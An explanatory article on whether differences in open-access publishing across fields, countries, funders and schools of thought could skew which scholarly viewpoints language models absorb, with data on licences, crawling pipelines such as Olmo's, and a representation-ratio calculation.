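# How open-access publishing affects which scholarly viewpoints language models absorb

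## How scholarly papers become training text

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that now often runs to trillions of tokens, and most of its information about research comes from that corpus. Developers gather much of the corpus from the web, where anyone can read open-access papers for free but publishers charge for the full text of paywalled ones. If some fields, countries and schools of thought publish openly more often than others, a model could absorb their viewpoints on disputed questions out of proportion to their share of the literature.

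Wingfield and Wingfield (2025), two University of Pretoria researchers, argue in *The hidden cost of open access* that AI systems "almost exclusively depend" on open literature. As a result, they write in the November issue of the *South African Journal of Science*, what counts as known comes to be based on "accessibility rather than merit". They argue that AI-written reviews leave out findings behind paywalls, even when those findings are central to the scholarly consensus. Many journals require authors or their funders to pay an article processing charge (APC) to publish an article openly. At leading international journals the APC often exceeds 40,000 to 60,000 rand, while a South African doctoral student's full bursary is 175,000 rand a year. On this account, models favour scholars who could afford the fee.

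The two-page commentary contains no measurements of training corpora or model answers, and the authors base their remark that chatbots cannot reliably place findings in time on their own use of ChatGPT. They also grant that preprints and repository copies are spreading, which fits poorly with the phrase "almost exclusively", since many of these copies are of papers that publishers sell. Their hypothesis is plausible, but whether it holds depends first on what "open" means.

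### Kinds of open access

The OpenAlex help page *Open access* defines a work as open if a reader can reach the full text without paying or logging in. About 37% of OpenAlex, a free catalogue of about 322 million scholarly works, meets this broad definition. The usual colour names for types of open access depend on where the free copy is hosted and what licence it has. Unpaywall, a database of free copies, uses nearly the same scheme but has no separate category for diamond.

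| Kind | Where the free copy is | Fee to the author | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Publisher's site, in a journal that is open throughout | Often an APC | Usually open |
| Diamond | Publisher's site, in a journal that is open throughout | None | Usually open |
| Hybrid | Publisher's site, in a subscription journal | Usually an APC | Open |
| Green | A repository, such as arXiv or a university archive | None for the repository copy | Any, or none |
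| Bronze | Publisher's site, in a subscription journal | None | None that grants further rights; the publisher may withdraw the copy |

The fee column weakens half of the Pretoria argument, because an author who cannot pay an APC can still publish in a diamond journal or deposit a manuscript. OpenAlex counts slightly more diamond works than gold ones, and more than half of all its open works are green. Ability to pay therefore affects who publishes openly in gold and hybrid journals, but it does not determine whose work can be read at all.

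Hook (2026), in *The machine use of human beings*, examined 124 million journal articles and found that when the only free copy was a green one, held in a repository, it was the submitted version in 88 to 93% of cases. A model trained on the repository copy of a paywalled paper is therefore usually trained on the manuscript as it stood before referees asked for changes.

### Free to read and free to reuse

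The licence is the obvious place to check whether a company may copy a paper into a corpus, which is a separate question from whether people can read it for free. Most open papers that carry a licence use one from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation that writes standard terms for sharing. The most permissive common one, CC BY, allows any reuse, even commercial, with credit to the author. Other clauses add restrictions: ShareAlike (SA) requires that adaptations carry the same licence, NonCommercial (NC) excludes commercial use, and NoDerivatives (ND) excludes adapted versions. Hook found that NC and ND licences together cover about a third of open articles in every year since 1990. CC BY covered 47% of the open articles of 2025, and another 11% had no recorded licence.

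Repositories also set their own conditions. Most papers on arXiv, the preprint server used heavily in physics, mathematics and computer science, carry a default licence that lets arXiv distribute them but, according to its *bulk data* page, gives no one else that right. Even so, anyone can download the full text in bulk through the cloud services named in arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview*. PubMed Central, the large American archive of biomedical papers, is stricter. Its *PMC Open Access Subset* terms make only part of the archive available for text mining and require automated retrieval to go through one of four designated services. OpenAlex leaves out SSRN, which hosts many social science preprints, because after a few downloads SSRN asks visitors to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out.

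Whether a developer may train on a paper depends on copyright law as well as the paper's licence. Decker, a professor of strategy at Birmingham Business School, points out that these licences were written for human readers, and that turning text into statistical patterns fits none of the older categories of copying, distribution or adaptation. For developers who want to honour the terms anyway, Creative Commons offers a cautious reading, under which they would leave out ND papers and use NC papers only if every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model, is non-commercial. But the terms bind only where copyright law requires permission, and often it does not. According to Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026), American courts decide case by case whether training is fair use. European Union law lets people mine works to which they have lawful access for research,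 and for other purposes unless the rights holder has opted out in a machine-readable form.

For this reason Creative Commons tells authors that a stricter licence is not an effective way to keep a paper out of training. In its September 2026 *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, the organisation kept its general advice to share openly but conceded that licensing alone cannot solve the problems AI has raised.

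Developers can therefore start from the same literature and select different papers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes only arXiv papers released under CC BY, CC BY-SA or a public-domain dedication. Its broader collection of openly licensed papers contains 6.3 million. A developer who takes any paper a crawler can fetch ends up with far more.

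### From crawl to answer

The best public record of that second approach comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its Olmo models together with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage. The institute's crawler, a program that visits web pages and downloads files, started from academic sites and paper repositories. It obeyed site owners' notices about what crawlers should leave alone, and it did not bypass paywalls. If a sociologist had published an article in a subscription journal and deposited the manuscript in a university repository, the crawler would have missed the journal's copy but could have picked up the manuscript. By December 2024 it had collected 238 million distinct PDF files.

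More than half of them never reached the model. Software discarded documents in languages other than English, spam, and files it could not convert cleanly to plain text, which left 160 million. Removing near-duplicates reduced that to 156 million, and removing documents with sensitive personal data reduced it to 148 million. A last round of filters removed, among other things, any document that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, which left 108 million. If the sociologist had written in Portuguese, or filled half the pages with regression tables, the filters would have discarded the manuscript, open access or not. Such filters could favor one school of thought over another even without paywalls, for instance where one side of a dispute argues from statistical tables and the other from interviews.

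The developer then decides what share of the training tokens each source or topic will get. This share, called a mixing weight, can differ from the source's share of the collected text. Academic PDFs made up about 10% of the tokens the Olmo team collected and 13.6% of those it used. Papers from arXiv went from 0.2% to 0.86%, because the team repeated them more than twice on average. To choose the weights, the team trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested each on a set of tasks, and fitted a statistical model to the results to predict the best mixture. For web pages, this procedure sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software. The developer favours these subjects on purpose, to do well on tests that emphasise them, and would still have that reason if every paper were free to read.

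In pretraining, the model processes the mixture of about 5.9 trillion tokens and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to predict each next token a little better. It mostly retains statistical patterns from the sociologist's paper rather than a stored copy, though Creative Commons notes that models occasionally memorise passages and reproduce them. The Olmo team followed pretraining with a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, called midtraining, in which selected academic PDFs made up 5%. Much of the rest was code, mathematics and machine-written exercises, including questions that the team generated from Reddit threads on academic subjects.

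Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. The model imitates example answers, learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and practises on scored tasks. This stage can change the opinions a model states, whatever the corpus contained. When asked about the sociologist's subject, the model may answer from its parameters alone, or it may use retrieval, which means searching for documents and processing them while it answers, in which case access matters again during the search.

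It is hard to establish how closely commercial developers follow this pattern. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for Claude Opus 5 under European Union rules, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source. Anthropic states that its own crawler respects paywalls and CAPTCHAs. But the company also lists commercially licensed text, private datasets and text from physical copies, none of which has to be free online. That is a reason to doubt "almost exclusively", although Anthropic does not disclose how much of any source is scholarly. Other developers have published no summary, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*ts the number of missing summaries at 20.

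### Measuring over-representation

The representation ratio, R, shows whether a corpus contains more or less of a group's work than its output would warrant:

R = (group's share of the scholarly text in the corpus) / (group's share of the scholarly literature)

An R of 1 means proportional representation. Suppose there are 1,000 papers of equal length on one disputed question, 300 by school A and 700 by school B. School A publishes 60% of its papers openly (180), and school B publishes 30% (210). In a corpus of only the open papers, school A supplies 180 of 390, or 46%, compared with 30% of the literature. Its R is 0.46 / 0.30, or about 1.5, and school B's is about 0.8. If half of each school's paywalled papers also enter the corpus by some other route, school A has 240 papers in it, school B has 455, and school A's R falls to 1.15.

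When a corpus contains only open papers, and the developer neither filters nor reweights them, R equals the group's open-access rate divided by the rate for the whole literature (here 0.60 / 0.39). A group's open-access rate cannot exceed 100%, so R cannot exceed 1 divided by the overall rate. At OpenAlex's overall rate of 37%, the maximum is about 2.7, and it falls as open publishing spreads. R can be as low as zero, as it is for a school that publishes only behind paywalls, however open everyone else becomes.

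### From access to opinion

R is fairly easy to compute for a field or a country, because catalogues record both. Computing it for a viewpoint takes more effort, because somebody has to read the papers and classify them by the position they take. This difference in effort is one reason discussions of the subject conflate three kinds of skew. Skew in topics means a corpus contains too much on some subjects and too little on others. Skew in cited papers means a model names some papers more often than their standing warrants. Skew in viewpoints means a model favours one side of a dispute.

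Any of these can occur without the others. For example, economists disagree over whether minimum wages reduce employment. A corpus could contain too little economics but still represent both camps in their true proportions. A model could cite only open papers and report the balance of findings correctly, provided that open and paywalled papers are split between the camps in the same proportions. It could also cite a well-chosen mixture of papers and still favor one side because of its post-training.

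To get from open access to a skew in viewpoints by way of the training corpus, five things have to be true.

1. Access differs between viewpoints. Scholars on one side of a dispute must publish openly more often than their opponents. A gap between chemistry and history would not be enough, since chemists and historians rarely answer the same question.
2. Training corpora reproduce the difference. Crawling, licence rules, language filters and mixing weights must leave the gap standing, and any of them could widen it, close it or reverse it.
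3. Other routes do not cancel it. Paywalled papers also enter corpora through licensing deals and pirated copies, and their findings enter through restatement, that is, through passages in other texts that report them. The less open side must still end up short.
4. Exposure changes recall. A model must reproduce an argument more readily when its corpus contains more copies or retellings of it, and the effect must be visible at ratios like 1.15 or 1.5 as well as at extreme ones.
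5. Recall changes stated positions. A model might have one side's papers at its fingertips and still describe the dispute evenly, or decline to take a side because its developer trained it to.

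## Which fields, countries and languages publish openly

Published open-access rates cover fields and countries, not viewpoints, but they are still informative because in some disputes scholars' views differ by field or country. For example, physicians and sociologists both write about why poorer people have worse health, and historians in Jakarta and Leiden both write about Dutch colonial rule.

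### Rates by field

*Snapshot 2024* (Herb, 2025) uses OpenAlex to count about 7 million articles, reviews, books and book chapters from 2024. The open share was 52% in the life sciences, 49% in the health sciences, 41% in the social sciences and 38% in the physical sciences. In a corpus of only open works, a health-science paper would be about 1.2 times as likely to appear as a social-science one. That would give slightly more weight to the physicians' side of the dispute over poverty and health.

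OpenAlex's physical sciences category also includes engineering, materials science, chemistry and computer science, which may explain why its figure is low even though physicists have shared papers on arXiv since the early 1990s. *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?* (2024) counts fields separately for papers in journals with an impact factor. About 54% of those papers in biology and biochemistry were open by some route, compared with 50% in physics, 33% in computer science and 29% in engineering. These papers predate Herb's, and the count leaves out conference papers, in which computer scientists publish much of their work.

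The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2024* (2025) gives a more detailed breakdown for France. It covers 160,000 publications from 2023 with at least one author at a French institution, and 67% of them were open by December 2024. Many works have both a repository copy and a free copy on the publisher's site, so the last two columns overlap.

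| Field (France) | Open | In a repository | On the publisher's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 67% | 42% |
| Physics and astronomy | 77% | 61% | 53% |
| Basic biology | 77% | 61% | 63% |
| Computer science | 65% | 52% | 31% |
| Engineering | 65% | 49% | 41% |
| Medical research | 60% | 37% | 54% |
| Humanities | 60% | 26% | 51% |
| Social sciences | 52% | 26% | 41% |

Medicine ranks well below physics here, although the health sciences rank above the physical sciences in OpenAlex. A field's rank therefore depends partly on the country and on how broadly the catalogue defines its categories.

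The large counts usually fold law, history and philosophy into broader groups, but doctoral theses give some indication of how open such fields are. According to the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research's *Le Baromètre français de la Science Ouverte 2025* (2026), more than 90% of French theses in mathematics are open, but fewer than half of those in law and in literature. French authors are allowed to delay putting a thesis online, and those who hope to turn it into a book have a reason to do so.

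### Why fields differ

Funders' rules probably explain much of the openness of biomedicine. Since 2008 the US National Institutes of Health has required the researchers it funds to deposit their papers in PubMed Central, at first within 12 months and, since July 2025, on the day of publication. Plan S, which a mostly European group of funders put into effect in 2021, requires immediate open access through a journal, platform or repository. *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026) examined 28.8 million papers published since 2009 and found that those supported by 36 large funders were more open than papers from other funders in every domain except the arts and humanities. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules, because researchers with grants also have more money for fees. Papers that reported no funding also became more open after 2020.

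Habit matters more in physics and mathematics. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) puts the open share in that field at 80.5% and attributes it to long-standing practice. Most other researchers could also share their work openly. Céspedes and colleagues note that publishers' policies would allow authors to deposit some version of more than 80% of research, yet only about a quarter of French work in the humanities and social sciences is in a repository.

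Historians, philosophers and legal scholars also publish much of their most important work as books, which publishers usually sell and article counts leave out. Their grants tend to be smaller, and few of the journals they used once offered an open option. That last obstacle has largely gone, at least in large publishers' journals. *Open Access Uptake by Discipline*, from the academic publishers' trade association STM, counts hybrid articles as gold. On that definition, gold was available for 39% of publications in the social sciences and humanities in 2015, against 67% in science, technology and medicine. By 2025 it was available for about 84% of both, and authors in the social sciences and humanities chose it slightly more often (54% against 52%). One reason is the spread of agreements under which a university pays a publisher for subscriptions and open publishing together.

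These figures may not describe the humanities as a whole. STM counts the social sciences and humanities together as 10% of the world's articles, reviews and conference papers, whereas the social sciences make up 29% of the works in Herb's count. The categories and document types differ, but a gap that large suggests that the publishers' data leave out many small journals and books.

### Older work

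Age matters at least as much as field. Maddi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Discoverability matters*, counted 194 million research articles from all years in OpenAlex. About 34% were open in the life sciences, 31% in the health sciences, 29% in the social sciences and 25% in the physical sciences. Each share is 12 to 18 percentage points below Herb's figure for 2024, though Herb also counted books. In Hook's data, which treat bronze articles as closed, 61% of articles from 2025 are open, compared with 30% of all articles since 1945. The newest articles would therefore have an R of about 2 in a corpus of only open papers.

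According to *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024), most new papers were open access by 2013–14 in the life sciences, by 2016 in medicine and by 2020–21 in the physical sciences. These dates are uncertain because Céspedes and colleagues, using the Web of Science catalogue, found that about three quarters of articles across all disciplines were still closed until 2020.

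If one school of thought did most of its writing in the 1970s and its critics did most of theirs in the 2010s, a corpus of only open-access work would favour the critics, whatever either side thought of open access. This imbalance shrinks somewhat over time, because publishers release some articles after a delay and embargoes on repository copies expire. For the same reason, Herb calls the bronze and green figures for 2024 provisional.

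### Countries and the cost of publishing

Fees alone don't explain which countries publish openly, since low-income countries have a smaller share of paywalled articles than high-income ones. *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context* (2025), from the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), classifies science and engineering articles in the Scopus catalogue. In 2022, the paywalled share was 24% in low-income countries, 57% in lower middle-income ones, 51% in upper middle-income ones and 39% in high-income ones. It was 29% for the European Union and the United Kingdom, 48% for the United States and 69% for India.

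The figures fit the argument about APCs down to the lower middle-income group. Wingfield and Wingfield put a typical American doctoral scholarship at about 450,000 rand. The APC at a leading journal equals 9 to 13% of that scholarship, but 23 to 34% of a South African bursary. They add that a grant does not always help, because the fee often exceeds the permitted publication budget or requires special permission. They also cite Klebel and Ross-Hellauer (2023) as showing that publishing funded by APCs mainly benefits researchers in wealthier countries.

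Of two equally good papers in the same journal, one can be open and the other paywalled because only one author's university has an agreement with the publisher. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 376 researchers in 76 countries for *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles*. One respondent, a full professor in India, complained of both subscription prices and "the exorbitant cost of publishing in open access". India's paywalled share rose from 60% in 2012 to 69% in 2022, while Europe's fell by almost half.

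Researchers in the poorest countries are an exception, publishing 62% of their articles in fully open journals, twice the rate in high-income countries. Many publishers waive their fees, and co-authors abroad may pay, as Céspedes and colleagues suggest happens in Brazil and Mexico. Researchers in middle-income countries can be ineligible for a waiver but still unable to afford the fee. The high rate in the poorest countries adds little text to a corpus, since they produced only 8,132 of these articles in 2022, less than 1% of the world total.

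### Journals without fees

Latin America avoided much of the fee problem because its universities, learned societies and governments fund and run many diamond journals. In *Diamond OA 2026*, Crawford (2026) counted 453,288 articles published in such journals worldwide in 2025, using the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a curated list. Latin America produced 92,157 of them, or 20%, and Brazil alone produced 45,021, more than any other country. Africa produced only 5,775. South African authors who cannot afford an APC therefore have few fee-free journals on their own continent, which strengthens the Wingfields' complaint.

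More than one source shows high open rates in Latin America. The Curtin Open Knowledge Initiative (COKI), an Australian research project, combines Unpaywall data with records of works that have a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register. COKI's *Open Access Dashboard*, updated in August 2026, puts the open share of works since 2000 at 84% in Peru, 83% in Ecuador and 82% in Costa Rica. The share is 76% on COKI's *Brazil* page, 41% on its *China* page and 40% on its *United States* page, which uses a snapshot a year older. *Sampling nodes and hyperedges via random walks on large hypergraphs* (2025), which estimates rates from a sample of OpenAlex, also finds the highest shares in South America and Africa.

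Brazil's rate nevertheless depends on where its researchers publish. Céspedes and colleagues found that 41 to 47% of papers from three Brazilian funders were open when they appeared with one of seven big commercial publishers, compared with 70 to 71% elsewhere. A corpus that relies on open copies would therefore contain a larger share of what Brazilians publish outside the big publishers than of what they publish with them. If the two kinds of journal attract different arguments, this could skew which Brazilian viewpoints a model absorbs.

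Indonesia has the highest rate of any large producer of research. COKI counts 2,581,385 open works out of 2,764,051, which is 93%. The total is plausible. The Conversation's *Indonesia publishes the most open access journals in the world* describes a system that has been non-profit since the 1970s, in which most scholars publish without paying, and a 2019 law that requires open licences. (Among journals that charge no fee, Brazil is now ahead, with 1,224 to Indonesia's 1,022 in Crawford's count.)

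The breakdown by kind is less reliable than the 93% figure. On COKI's *Indonesia* page, two thirds of the works that are free on publishers' sites count as hybrid, meaning that they appeared in subscription journals, but Indonesia has few such journals. Many of these works probably come from fully open journals that are missing from the directories behind the classification. Scholars also cite Indonesian works less, about 3 times each in COKI's data, compared with about 13 times for Brazilian works and 34 for American ones, although part of the difference comes from Indonesia's output being more recent.

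### Open but hard to find

English-only filters like the Olmo team's remove articles in Indonesian or Portuguese, even when they are free to read. Scholars who also publish in English would then be represented in the training data only by their English work, which they may have written for a different audience.

A crawler can download a paper that has no DOI, but monitors such as COKI and the French ministry's leave the paper out of their figures. The University of Montpellier's *Open Science Barometer* warns that it may under-represent the humanities and social sciences, partly for this reason. The true open share of these fields could be higher than the measured one if the missing works are mostly in free journals, or lower if they are mostly printed books.

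The catalogues miss whole journals too. *Beyond openness* (2025) compares OpenAlex with Wanfang, a Chinese database. OpenAlex included 70% of Wanfang's journals in biology and 64% in medicine, but only 30% in economics and 19% in philosophy and religion (7 of 37). These gaps distort the representation ratio, R, because its denominator is a group's share of the literature. If a catalogue leaves out most Chinese philosophy journals, Chinese philosophy can have an R of 1 in a corpus that contains hardly any of it.

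A crawler that follows links from well-known sites could also miss small journals, even though they are free to read. Nearly half of the fee-free articles in Crawford's count come from journals that never published more than 59 articles in a year. Many of these journals are hosted on a university's own server, which may have few links pointing to it and may go offline.

Patents provide some evidence that open papers can go unnoticed. Maddi and colleagues compared the papers that patents cite with all the papers in the same broad domains. Patents cited diamond papers at between a seventh and an eleventh of the expected rate, and bronze papers, which sit on the sites of established publishers, at about twice the expected rate. The diamond papers that patents did cite were about as close in content to the inventions as the paywalled ones were. The comparison is imperfect because its four broad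 domains don't separate engineering from mathematics, and many diamond journals cover subjects of no use to inventors. Patent citations also come from searches by people rather than crawlers. Still, a gap this large makes it unlikely that all free papers are equally easy to find.

### Baseline rates

Open-access rates also depend on the definition used. A cautious developer would leave out bronze articles because they carry no licence, and one who collects only from publishers' sites would miss green-only articles, whose only free copy is in a repository. Excluding bronze and green-only articles lowers the open share of 2024 output in Herb's data from 43% to 36%.

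The definition of open access barely affects the comparison between fields. In a corpus of only open works, R goes from 1.22 to 1.28 for the life sciences and from 0.88 to 0.85 for the physical sciences. The definition matters much more for countries, because so many free American papers are bronze or available only in repositories (green). The Indonesian rate is 2.3 times the American rate when all types of open access are included, and about four times the American rate when bronze and green are excluded.

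Database errors add to the uncertainty. The blog Scholarly Communication Analytics found more than four million OpenAlex records with contradictory information about access. France's national rate dropped to 62% in the 2025 edition of the monitor, and the Ministry of Higher Education and Research traced the fall to a technical change at Unpaywall that lowered the figures for every year since 2013. Differences of two or three percentage points between groups therefore mean little.

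The table gives rates with and without these copies. The rows for 2024 include books and chapters, while those for all years cover only articles. The country figures in the last column are approximate because they come from rounded counts.

| Group | Source | Open by any route | Without bronze or green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, 2024 | Herb | 52% | 45% |
| Health sciences, 2024 | Herb | 49% | 43% |
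| Social sciences, 2024 | Herb | 41% | 33% |
| Physical sciences, 2024 | Herb | 38% | 30% |
| Life sciences, all years | Maddi and colleagues | 34% | 19% |
| Health sciences, all years | Maddi and colleagues | 31% | 18% |
| Social sciences, all years | Maddi and colleagues | 29% | 15% |
| Physical sciences, all years | Maddi and colleagues | 25% | 13% |
| Indonesia, 2000–2025 | COKI | 93% | about 80% |
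| Brazil, 2000–2025 | COKI | 76% | about 55% |
| China, 2000–2025 | COKI | 41% | about 30% |
| United States, 2000–2024 | COKI | 40% | about 20% |

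## Whether open and paywalled papers in one field argue differently

Differences in open-access rates between fields or countries affect which side of a dispute a model learns more from only if papers on one side of that dispute are more often open access than papers on the other.

Suppose 1,000 papers address whether minimum wages reduce employment. In 600, the authors conclude that they do (view A), and in 400, that they do not (view B). If 42% of each group is open, the open set holds 252 papers for A and 168 for B, so B's share is still 40%. If instead 30% of the A papers and 60% of the B papers are open, the open set holds 180 for A and 240 for B. The total is again 420 papers, but B's share is now 57%, so the minority view in the literature is the majority view in a corpus of the open papers.

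The shift depends on the ratio between the two open rates and not on how high they are:

(B papers / A papers in the open set) = (B papers / A papers in the literature) × (B's open rate / A's open rate)

In the example, 400/600 × 0.60/0.30 = 1.33, or four open B papers for every three open A papers. Open-access rates of 10% for A and 20% for B would give the same ratio. Growth in open access therefore corrects the balance only if the less open side's rate catches up with the other's.

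A direct test would be simple to design. A researcher would collect the papers on one dispute, classify each by the side it takes without knowing whether it is open, and compare the two sides' open rates, adjusting for year and country. About 40 papers a side would be enough to detect a gap between open rates of 30% and 60%, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. A gap of seven percentage points would require about 600 a side. The closest studies compare open and paywalled papers on something that may correlate with position, such as the results, the funder or the school of thought, rather than on position itself.

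### Reported results

Medicine has the largest such comparison. In *The intriguing evolution of effect sizes in biomedical research over time*, Monsarrat and Vergnes (2017) used software to extract 814,120 effect sizes from 13.3 million abstracts in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. The effect sizes were ratios expressing how much a treatment or exposure changes the risk of an outcome, with 1 meaning no change. The researchers compared 92,040 open-access abstracts with 155,299 others. The open-access abstracts generally reported smaller effects, but the same proportion of their results were statistically significant. A model trained only on the open-access abstracts would encounter apparent effects just as often, but the effects would generally be smaller.

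That does not establish a difference in viewpoint, because the two sets of papers cover different questions. They may also come from different regions. Monsarrat and Vergnes found larger effects in abstracts from Asia, Africa and South America than in those from Europe, Oceania and North America. *Citation advantage for open access articles in European Radiology* (2019) compares 86 open and 414 paywalled studies from one journal. Only 13% of the open studies had a corresponding author in Asia, against 37% of the paywalled ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in subspecialty or in how often the title mentioned the findings. If this regional pattern is common in medicine, open papers might report smaller effects simply because fewer of them come from Asia. Their viewpoints could also be skewed on questions where Asian and Western doctors disagree, but neither study recorded what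 the papers argued.

Meta-analyses allow a closer comparison, since they pool studies of one question. *Aerobic Intermittent Hypoxic Training Is Not Beneficial for Maximal Oxygen Uptake* (2025) covers experiments in which people exercised in low-oxygen air. For one measure of oxygen uptake, open and paywalled studies did not differ significantly (p = 0.17). For power output, the open studies reported larger effects (p = 0.005), the opposite of the pattern in PubMed. But open access was confounded with decade and country of publication, so the difference may have nothing to do with access.

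Sometimes a review team compares open and paywalled papers on a small scale without planning to. *Prevalence of Anxiety Among Medical, Dental, and Nursing Students* (2026), a review of studies from the Balkans, at first included only open-access papers. After peer review, the researchers dropped that restriction and gained one clearly relevant study, for a total of nine. They could not say in which direction selective availability might have biased their estimate.

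### Who paid for the research

In medicine, a paper's funder is probably a better clue to its position than the size of the effect it reports. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials. Companies had paid for 409 of them at least in part, and 364 of those (89%) favoured the intervention. Bias may not fully explain this, because companies tend to pay for large trials of treatments that have already done well in small ones. Still, if company-funded papers were open access much more often than independent ones, a corpus of open papers would lean towards the companies' products.

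Until 2016, papers from large drug companies were slightly less likely to be open access than papers in the same subjects overall. *Production and uptake of Open Access publications involving the private sector* (Yegros-Yegros and van Leeuwen, 2018) counted about 91,000 papers with authors at 23 large drug companies between 2009 and 2016. Of these, 32.2% were open, compared with 36.2% of all papers in the subjects where the companies mostly published.

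Drug companies appear to have kept their lead over universities in open-access publishing. In *Benchmarking open access publication rates for the pharmaceutical industry* (2024), Rees, Philippon and colleagues compared the 40 drug companies with the highest earnings with 40 universities that publish a lot of medical research. Among articles one to two years old, 76.6% of the companies' papers were open, compared with 69.5% of the universities' papers. The companies published a larger share in hybrid journals (22% against 11%).

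A gap of this size would change the balance of a dispute only slightly. In the extreme case, company researchers all favour a drug, university researchers all doubt it, and the companies write 40% of the papers. Company papers are 1.10 times as likely to be open, so they would make up about 42% of the open papers. The real effect should be smaller, since many university researchers agree with the companies and many papers have authors from both.

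Licences can affect whether a corpus over-represents or under-represents company-funded research. Ellison, Koder and colleagues (2019), in *Open access policies of leading medical journals*, checked the 2017 policies of 35 journals with very high citation rates. All 35 made papers free to read in some form within a year, but only 21 offered immediate open access under CC BY. Of those 21, all but *The BMJ* offered CC BY only to authors with non-commercial funders. If *The Lancet* published two trials of the same drug, one publicly funded and one funded by a company, only the first could carry CC BY. A developer who collects anything free to read could take both trials, while one who insists on CC BY could take only the publicly funded one. Company research from leading journals could therefore be slightly over-represented in a free-to-read corpus and badly under-represented in a CC BY corpus.

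These policies may have changed since 2017, but the complaint persists. In *Enabling equitable open access to commercially funded research publications*, Schmidt, Winchester and colleagues (2026) write that many high-impact journals still limit or refuse open access for company-funded papers, even when the company would pay. Three of the five authors work for drug companies, and the article is an opinion piece without a new count. Winchester, who also worked on the 2017 survey, is at Oxford PharmaGenesis, a communications firm that serves the drug industry. Rees also works there, and takes figures from a dashboard run by Open Pharma, a group that encourages drug companies to publish openly. The firm has an interest in showing that companies want openness and that journals hold them back. Yegros-Yegros and van Leeuwen, at Leiden University, have no such stake, but their data stop in 2016.

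Other counts are harder to interpret. *A research intelligence approach to assess the research impact* (2022) maps the 2018 output of Dutch university medical centres, where laboratory research was open more often than clinical research. Its authors suggest that companies pay for part of the clinical work and often give researchers no incentive to publish openly. This difference in topic would affect viewpoints only where laboratory scientists and clinicians disagree. *Publication of clinical trials on medicinal products* (2022) follows up trials authorised in Hungary and finds that about 71% of the resulting papers were open. None of the factors it examined made openness more likely, but companies had started 320 of the 329 trials, which left only nine others for comparison.

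*Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether company involvement was linked to open access and to favourable results. It covered 23 trials of apps and websites that treat insomnia, which gave 28 comparisons between a digital treatment and a control group. In 12 of the 28, the company behind the product had funded the trial or employed some of its authors. These 12 were more often open access (p = 0.022) and more often of lower methodological quality (p = 0.027) than the rest. Trials with company links were therefore overrepresented among open papers in this small field, but they did not report significantly better results for the product. With only 28 comparisons, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in results.

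The most important question is whether companies pay for open access more readily when a result suits them. *Open Science for private Interests?* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds that open science can serve commercial ends, including publication planning. To test whether companies pay selectively, someone would have to compare how often each company's favourable and unfavourable papers are open access.

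### Schools of thought

Heterodox economists, such as the Post-Keynesians, reject central assumptions of mainstream theory and have their own journals. According to open-access.network's *Open Access in Economics and Business Studies*, a German guide updated in August 2025, most journal articles in economics have already appeared as working papers, which are usually free. Fewer than 10% of the field's journals are fully open access, so whether a school's arguments are free to read still depends largely on whether its members post working papers.

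Some heterodox economics journals have told authors not to release their research as working papers, which kept it from anyone without a subscription. Dobusch and Kapeller (2012), in *A Guide to Paradigmatic Self-Marginalization*, studied citations in heterodox journals to explain why heterodox ideas remain marginal. Wray (2014), in *What's Wrong with Heterodox Economics Journals?*, summarises one of the harmful habits they describe as "make your papers scarce". Wray accepted the point despite having just become co-editor of the *Journal of Post Keynesian Economics*, which is particularly criticised, and an editor has little reason to concede this if it is untrue. But Wray doesn't report what share of heterodox or mainstream papers is open, so the size of any gap remains unknown.

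*Heterodox Economics and Dissemination of Research through the Internet* (Novarese and Zimmermann, 2008) examined papers announced through the email lists of RePEc, a free index of economics research. Readers downloaded the heterodox papers more often than the mainstream ones, especially relative to the number of subscribers to each list. The researchers also concluded that heterodox economists could take part more than they did. A crawler collects a working paper once, however often people have downloaded it, so the number of papers posted matters more for a corpus than their popularity.

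Both accounts are more than ten years old, and heterodox economists now have several ways to post their work. The Munich Personal RePEc Archive, with over 60,000 publications, generally accepts papers from individual researchers, so authors don't need to belong to a prestigious institute with its own series. SSRN is far larger, with about 1.6 million full texts, more than half of them in economics and business, but its CAPTCHAs obstruct crawlers. If mainstream economists rely on SSRN more than heterodox economists do, the mainstream advantage in free papers would be smaller in a training corpus than it is for human readers.

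Counting papers may also be a poor measure of how much of each side a model learns. Wray notes that heterodox authors cite the mainstream heavily, often to refute it, while mainstream authors seldom cite them. Heterodox papers therefore tend to contain a fair amount of mainstream argument, even if only as a target, and mainstream papers usually contain no heterodox argument. A corpus with equal numbers of both would still contain more mainstream argument than heterodox.

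Medicine and economics are poor guides to disciplines whose rival schools publish in different forms. If continental philosophers publish more of their arguments in books and analytic philosophers more of theirs in articles, free archives such as PhilPapers and the PhilSci-Archive would overrepresent analytic arguments. In law, free student-edited reviews and paywalled journals could attract different arguments about the same statute. Both patterns are plausible, but establishing either would require counting publications by school or position.

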